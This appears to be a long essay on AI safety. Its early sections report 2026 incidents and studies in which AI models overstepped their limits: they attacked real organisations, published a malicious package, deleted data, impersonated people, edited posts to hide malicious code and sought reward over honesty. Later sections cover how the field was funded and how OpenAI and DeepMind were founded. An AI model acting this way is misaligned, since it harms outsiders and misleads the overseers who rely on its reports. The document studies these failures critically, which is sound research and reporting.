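A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a reward, as long as the right behaviour is rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewarded finished tasks, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set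 reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

They did this with an early and a late version of o3, both from a training run without safety training. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
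|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training was honest mainly when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

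None of this describes the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose, so Turner's warning that reward need not become a system's goal still stands. But a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading, and ordinary tests would not reveal this.

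### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that some of its models had escaped from a test environment. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth case. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model had to find a secret piece of data on a computer in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

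- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most software written in the Python language. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
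- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first saw these cases mainly as operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now blamed "biased reasoning", meaning that the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", meaning that they were willing to risk harm to complete a task. It considered the incidents serious but found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents.

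The other case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

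In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

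AISI concluded that nobody had told the model to deceive and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing its task. AISI accepted part of the blame because it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and because a faulty prompt in some runs led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. However, the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

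In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarised Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. This was harsher than Anthropic's September verdict, and reasonably so, because inventing people and editing posts went beyond recklessness.

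### Did the model believe its victims were fictional?

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the incident was mostly a factual mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether it did. They restarted the model in a simulation just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications to its notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation.

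After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in three of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional were poor. When asked directly, it pointed out in 90% of its answers that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as suspicious. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they did not have the training data to check.

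They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its written reasoning for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
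| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it considered the attack wrong or forbidden, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical difficulties that a more skilled model might overcome.

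The models' suspicions about the test distort the figures in both directions. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would attack real people. The newer Claude models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute its successors' improvement to better alignment.

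### What training contributed

Anthropic tested for such behaviour in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, in which the only way to finish the task was to attack a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked it, but a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to be more prone to hacking its rewards did so in 38% of runs. So the tendency to hack rewards, which sent a boat round in circles, can carry over to breaking into computers in a more capable system.

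The other influence was training that rewards a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Anthropic had prepared exercises of this kind but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because staff found the version without them much more usable. It now thinks this was a mistake. It later took a copy from midway through training and gave it more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

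This comparison is encouraging about faults that developers know about, because a change in training substantially reduced one of them. It also supports the fear that competition and convenience lead companies to accept less safety, because Anthropic chose the more usable model.

### Findings that fit the old argument

The incidents closely match its central claim. Mythos 5 had no grudge against the maintainer or the users of PyPI, who were useful for completing its task. It also sought means that would help with many other tasks, as instrumental convergence predicts. In the PyPI case, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use login details for payment services.

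But it sought these things only for the current exercise. Bostrom's argument concerns agents that gather resources and protect themselves over the long term, and neither investigation found a model with a lasting plan of that kind. Thorstad's objection that wanting some power is different from wanting enough to disempower humanity also applies.

The models' motives were also less strange than the early writers expected. Putting the job ahead of other people and making excuses for it are familiar human failings. The boat could not recognise that it was doing anything wrong, but today's models can usually explain what is wrong with an action and often refuse to take it for that reason.

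### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes much as an ordinary person would, and that MIRI's early writings had led readers to expect this to be very hard. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them.

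Bostrom had drawn the same distinction nine years earlier in *Superintelligence*, so MIRI did not invent it to escape the evidence. Still, Barnett had a point, because the machine in Yudkowsky's story of the burning building does not understand what the man meant, and many readers took that to be the problem. If an AI can judge outcomes as people do, its developers can use those judgements to train it, an option missing from the story.

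Mythos 5 is the best evidence so far for MIRI's distinction. The same model, with the same notes, could state that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. Six of the seven models in the comparison did this at least sometimes. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would do harm, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

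Knowledge of right and wrong had some influence on most of the models, since those that stopped often gave ethical reasons. The failure MIRI's distinction describes happened often in one model, but the experiments do not show that it must happen or that training cannot correct it.

### Are the tests contrived?

Critics complain that researchers construct situations that leave a model little choice but to misbehave. This is a fair objection to using the blackmail study as a forecast, because its 96% figure applies only to the study's fictional scenario, and Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use. Such studies can still show that a behaviour is possible, even if the test conditions rarely occur in practice.

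The objection has less force against the incidents of 2026, because nobody designed those exercises to provoke attacks on outsiders. But the conditions were unusual, because the models were supposed to hack something, their normal filters were off, and some of the tasks seemed impossible. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI is unwilling to estimate how often it would occur elsewhere.

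The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence in the AISI case. AISI is not a developer, GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and the company with the most to gain from the publicity admitted a mistake in its training.

Independent checks of this kind are rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie classified the papers alone, so the result is only indicative. Two organisations did run separate experiments on Mythos 5 and reached similar conclusions, although they discussed their findings with each other.

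### Systems far more capable than these

Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but even this perfect score cannot rule out one attempt in every hundred such situations. If the true rate were *p* and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attempts would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is still 5% when *p* is about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million to the same standard would take about three million clean runs. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 300 runs covered 100 scenarios three times each and all of them concerned hacking.

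More runs would not solve the problem, because a general-purpose system can meet a practically unlimited range of situations, and Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can cover them. In April 2026, before it had discovered any of the incidents, Anthropic concluded in a report that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". The safety non-profit Redwood Research discusses that report critically. Anthropic's pre-release checks on Mythos 5 then did not reveal how that model would behave. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

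Researchers also cannot safely give a system a real chance to overpower humanity, and a simulated chance is a poor substitute if the system can recognise it. The models in these studies could be caught, because a maintainer read the code and AISI's security staff noticed the unusual traffic. Their behaviour therefore does not show what a system would do if nobody could stop it.

The present results also may not apply to later models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated challenges, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The researchers who measured that drop could not tell how much came from better motives and how much from a better ability to recognize tests.

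## Financial and institutional records: who paid for the field

A few people, most of them rich from technology companies or cryptocurrency, paid for much of the AI safety field. There is little evidence that they told anyone what to believe. Dependence on one donor is common in the field. Redwood Research, which was asked to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

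Most of the evidence comes from tax returns, grant databases and the organisations' own reports. American charities must publish an annual return, Form 990, which lists income, spending and the pay of senior staff. The public version leaves out donors' names, so these have to come from the donors or recipients. An institute inside a university does not file its own return.

### The Singularity Institute and MIRI

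The returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show how small the first AI safety organisation was for most of its history.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 2015 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | $5.9 million | $2.1 million | $7.6 million |
| 2020 | $7.8 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million |
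| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |

Spending peaked in 2020 and income in 2021. Two cryptocurrency gifts made up more than three-quarters of 2021 donations: about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

MIRI then relied on its savings. MIRI (2024) explained that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had not needed the money. In 2024 it earned more from its investments than it received in donations. It had expected to spend $5.6 million that year, but its tax return shows that it spent $6.5 million, so its own reports are useful for learning its plans but less reliable on its finances.

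Yudkowsky's pay rose from $103,120 in 2014 to $188,233 in 2022 and $599,970 in 2024, when it was about 9% of MIRI's spending. MIRI's tax returns don't include a reason for the increase. In 2021, MIRI paid a programmer, Edward Kmett, almost exactly as much as Yudkowsky received in 2024.

### Five other organisations

The sums in this table are single grants, gifts or loans, which give an idea of scale but are not annual budgets.

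| Organisation | Founders | Purpose | Funding | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (2005) | Nick Bostrom | Research on humanity's long-term prospects | About £13 million from Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (2012) | Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith, Andrew Critch | Teaching reasoning techniques | About $1 million from Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Held about 60 workshops by early 2020; began a revised programme in 2025 |
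| Future of Life Institute (2014) | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Reducing extreme risks from powerful technologies | Cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million, 2021 | Active; campaigns and rates AI companies on safety |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2016) | Stuart Russell and colleagues | Technical research on AI that serves human preferences | About $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Continues at the university |
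| Lightcone Infrastructure (2021) | Oliver Habryka and colleagues | Websites and meeting places for people working on humanity's future | Loan of about $20 million from Tallinn, 2022 | Runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus |

Rich donors funded the Future of Humanity Institute but could not make Oxford keep it open. The university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute blamed growing friction with the faculty's administration.

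Donors sometimes supported academic groups through an outside charity rather than through the university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Critch founded, buys services and hires staff for academic groups that find their universities too slow. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) records a grant of $403,890 for BERI's work with Russell's centre.

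Several of these organisations grew out of one another. The Center for Applied Rationality began inside the Singularity Institute, and in 2016 announced it would focus on the thinking skills of people who work on AI risk. Lightcone grew out of the team that revived LessWrong, and for years it was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality. In 2022 it bought a former hotel in Berkeley, the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million and turned it into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and retreats. Tallinn's loan paid for the purchase and some of the renovation. Lightcone also received money from FTX, which tried to recover it after going bankrupt.

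### The main donors

| Donor | Recipient and amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute: about $1.6 million in total | From 2006 |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute: $10 million | 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI: about $14 million in four grants | 2016–2020 |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI: $30 million | 2017 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute: cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million | 2021 |
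| Vitalik Buterin | MIRI: about $4.4 million | 2021 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Various groups, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund: about $34 million, including other donors' shares | 2025 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | MIRI: $10 million | 2026 |

The largest figure, for Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, is the least certain. He gave Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency that people had sent him unasked, and selling so many at once would have lowered their price.

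Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of advisers recommend grants. The post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the 89 organisations that the fund recommended in 2025, based on their websites, and puts AI's share of the funding at about 86%.

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) describes MIRI's first fundraiser in six years. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, so the 350 people supplied about 11% of the total.

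MIRI also suspected that a fall in cryptocurrency prices had held back its fundraiser, since donors with cryptocurrency wealth had given generously in boom years. When an organisation relies on a few large donors, its income depends on their finances, even if they ask for nothing in return.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Holden Karnofsky did more than anyone else to bring effective altruism's money into AI safety, but he began as a critic. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, looked for charities with strong evidence that they worked. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and it was a shame many people laughed them off, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for donors.

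Donors kept asking about the institute. In May 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave three main objections to its reasoning.

1. **Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous.** Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a proof that its AI was safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on. The proof might use the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have a false picture of the world. Cryptographers still found mistakes of this kind in their security proofs after decades of practice, and complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them in stages.
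2. **The institute ignored the difference between tools and agents.** Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought that developers could build very powerful AI as a tool and use it to study safety, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.
3. **The institute's scenario was too specific.** It relied on a sudden jump to AI that far surpassed people at everything. Karnofsky expected more limited systems to change the world first. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

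Some people told him that developers would probably build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrace their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would not use a theory of Friendliness either.

The second objection has held up worst. AI companies now compete to sell agents, and a tool's advice protects people only if they understand it well enough to reject a bad plan. The third objection was partly right. The institute's mathematics has had little effect on how companies build AI, but alignment has become a central problem in the field.

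Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. Its staff believed they were unusually rational but had achieved little, and they spent much of their time on LessWrong and rationality training. They set few goals that anyone could check. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating.

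Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation, and noted that the institute's leading members rejected it too. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied beneath Karnofsky's post that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. Contributions rose from $664,000 in 2011 to $1.3 million in 2013, so the criticism apparently did not deter donors.

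### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky published a summary of his change of mind on 6 September 2016 and a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a GiveWell project.

In 2012 he had been struck most by how few experts supported the institute. He assumed that computer scientists had good counterarguments they did not bother to state, and guessed that one of them was the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the risk and had never looked into it.

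Karnofsky thought the message of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was very similar to the institute's, though more carefully stated, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, public figures praised the book, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Reports from a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

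He also learned more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and modern systems were much harder to inspect than he had expected.

This was a sensible way to interpret the experts' silence, which had counted as evidence against the risk only while he believed they had examined the question. Finding that they had not does not show that the risk is large. To conclude that it was, he had to rely on the arguments themselves, which he came to trust more partly because he had come to trust the effective altruists who made them.

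His friendships may also have influenced him. By March 2017 he shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. But friendship alone does not explain the change, because by 2007 he already knew people who worried about AI, and he still wrote his critique five years later.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the judgement of individual leaders, and that his own change of mind was a major factor in its decision to fund AI safety.

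He accepted MIRI's concern about AI but not necessarily its solution, and he still had doubts about the organization. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017). The same document announced a further $3.75 million over three years.

### The OpenAI grant

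Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant to OpenAI, a company-like laboratory that was building advanced AI and was then still a non-profit. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership, and in March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

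Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why it gave OpenAI a grant. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed society within twenty years, a leading developer would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this relationship rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

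The size of the OpenAI grant shows how much Open Philanthropy valued access to a developer. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 to the institute in the same month, about a fifteenth as much. The OpenAI grant was also more than twice the total of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI.

To its credit, Open Philanthropy discloses Karnofsky's ties to Amodei and Christiano on the page, but those ties are still a conflict of interest. OpenAI staff also reviewed the page before publication, so it is not an independent account.

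Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky said that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. He acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had done the world more harm than good. If they are right, the grant may have added to the harm by supporting OpenAI's early growth and giving it credibility among people who cared about safety. The grant's effect is hard to judge because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without him on the board.

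Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025.

### MIRI turns from mathematics to public advocacy

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on what it later called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and think about itself. One problem concerned an AI that designs its own successor and must verify that the successor reasons reliably. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent mathematical system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relied on such a system would have trouble proving that a successor with the same rules was trustworthy.

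Christiano and others tried to get around this by letting the system assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own beliefs. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that Christiano was still developing this work from a workshop the year before. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems so others could work on them.

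In 2017 MIRI shifted its main focus to a new programme that involved more engineering. In 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for something better. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

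Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away. The second was that the public and politicians had proved more receptive than MIRI had thought possible. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was.

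These examples show that people were paying attention, which is much easier to achieve than a treaty. Bourgon wrote that such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

One staff member added a dissent to the announcement. The staff member thought that MIRI's real advantage was in research, and that technical arguments to regulators and AI companies would achieve more over the next few years than appeals to the public. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

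MIRI's shorter accounts of its past are less reliable. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said that from 2000 to about 2022 its main focus was technical research on building advanced AI without catastrophe. But Bourgon had written that MIRI's first aim was to speed AI up, and that from about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities. MIRI's tax return, *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), does not reflect the latest change and still gives its mission as making sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact.

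### How much influence donors had

Donors probably did not dictate MIRI's views, given when it changed course. MIRI began to turn towards advocacy in 2023, when it had almost $24 million in net assets and no fundraiser under way, so it could risk disappointing them.

Several donors also disagreed with the groups they funded. In 2012, Karnofsky thought that Thiel, one of the Singularity Institute's best-known supporters, probably did not share its main views, since Thiel wanted faster innovation. Tallinn was closer to the institute, but in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011) he wanted more practical safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. The institute's main research programme instead became mathematics.

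Donors can shape a field without giving orders. They decide which organisations survive, and researchers who know what a foundation likes may choose their projects to suit it. Someone whose proposal interests no major donor may leave the field without writing about it, and no grant database will list that person. Open Philanthropy recognised part of this problem in a 2017 footnote to the OpenAI grant, which warned that an organisation that gets most of its money from one donor may become accountable mainly to that donor. The donor must then either give advice that may distort the organisation's work or leave it with almost no oversight. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was less comfortable with its share of other AI safety groups' budgets than with its share of OpenAI's.

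AI companies may soon be the main source of such money. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects a windfall for the effective altruism movement, which is still recovering from the collapse of FTX. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

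Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth. For Redwood, this is still mostly a worry about the future, because Coefficient Giving's wealth came largely from Facebook. But Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. If its founders and staff also become major donors to AI safety, many of the people who check Anthropic's models will rely on funding that shrinks when the company's share price falls.

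## Emails, court filings and founding documents: how the ideas reached AI companies, 2010 to 2021

People who feared AI helped to start AI companies long before those companies' shares became a possible source of money for AI safety. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least one founder who thought advanced AI might wipe out humanity. OpenAI's beginnings are unusually well documented because a lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public.

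### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit of 2010

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), about theoretical agents that learn to perform optimally in many kinds of unknown environment. Nobody could build such an agent, because it would need unlimited computing power, but Legg used the theory to define extreme intelligence. The Singularity Institute awarded him a $10,000 prize.

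In 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. He thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance that it would cause extinction soon afterwards at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. As in his 2008 comments to Yudkowsky, he doubted that anyone could solve safety before designing the AI. He also warned that if large companies or governments began to panic in secret, they might start an arms race.

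DeepMind found its first large investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Demis Hassabis spoke there in August 2010 about ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). JPT's *DeepMind and Google* defines AGI as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to the blog Millicosm's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis.

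Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess. At a party at Thiel's house, he remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's founders the next day. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the conversation, according to Business Insider, so he would probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky.

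Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to *DeepMind and Google* in the magazine *1843*. He had said at the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long, and he did not invest out of fear. By late 2012 he had declined to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to a GreaterWrong review of Mallaby's book. Jaan Tallinn, who did fear AI, invested only in the later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million.

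### Puerto Rico, 2015

A year later, the Future of Life Institute brought together writers on superintelligence, such as Bostrom, and leading AI researchers, including Hassabis, at a conference in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. Afterwards, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The attached research agenda covered unemployment, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons alongside the control of superintelligent machines.

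Thousands of people signed the letter, including DeepMind's three founders. It did not mention extinction, so a signature is poor evidence that someone feared extinction. But the letter made safety a respectable topic for computer scientists, and within days Elon Musk pledged his $10 million. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications.

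### The founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On 25 May he emailed Musk, who had also praised the book. A LessWrong member later collected their correspondence in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

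Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. He thought that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would own the technology on behalf of the world. In June he suggested that five people should govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was not obvious.

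His argument has a gap, because even if nobody can stop a technology, a new competitor can make it arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Nobody raises this problem in the published emails of 2015. Altman did want safety to be "a first-class requirement", and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk told his colleagues to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to a message on Tech Emails, which hosts exhibits from the lawsuit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put in $38 million in OpenAI's first years.

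OpenAI's founders often expressed fear of DeepMind in their emails. On the day OpenAI launched, 11 December 2015, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make the new staff "massive counteroffers", and he wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, one mind would rule the world.

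Rationalist writing also reached OpenAI's leaders directly. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on Slate Star Codex. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help the least careful people. Someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk the post on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. "Open", he wrote, meant that everyone should share the benefits, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", but he thought openness would help with recruitment for now. In March, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a milder answer for *Wired*, saying that giving away research might not always be best.

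### The dispute over control

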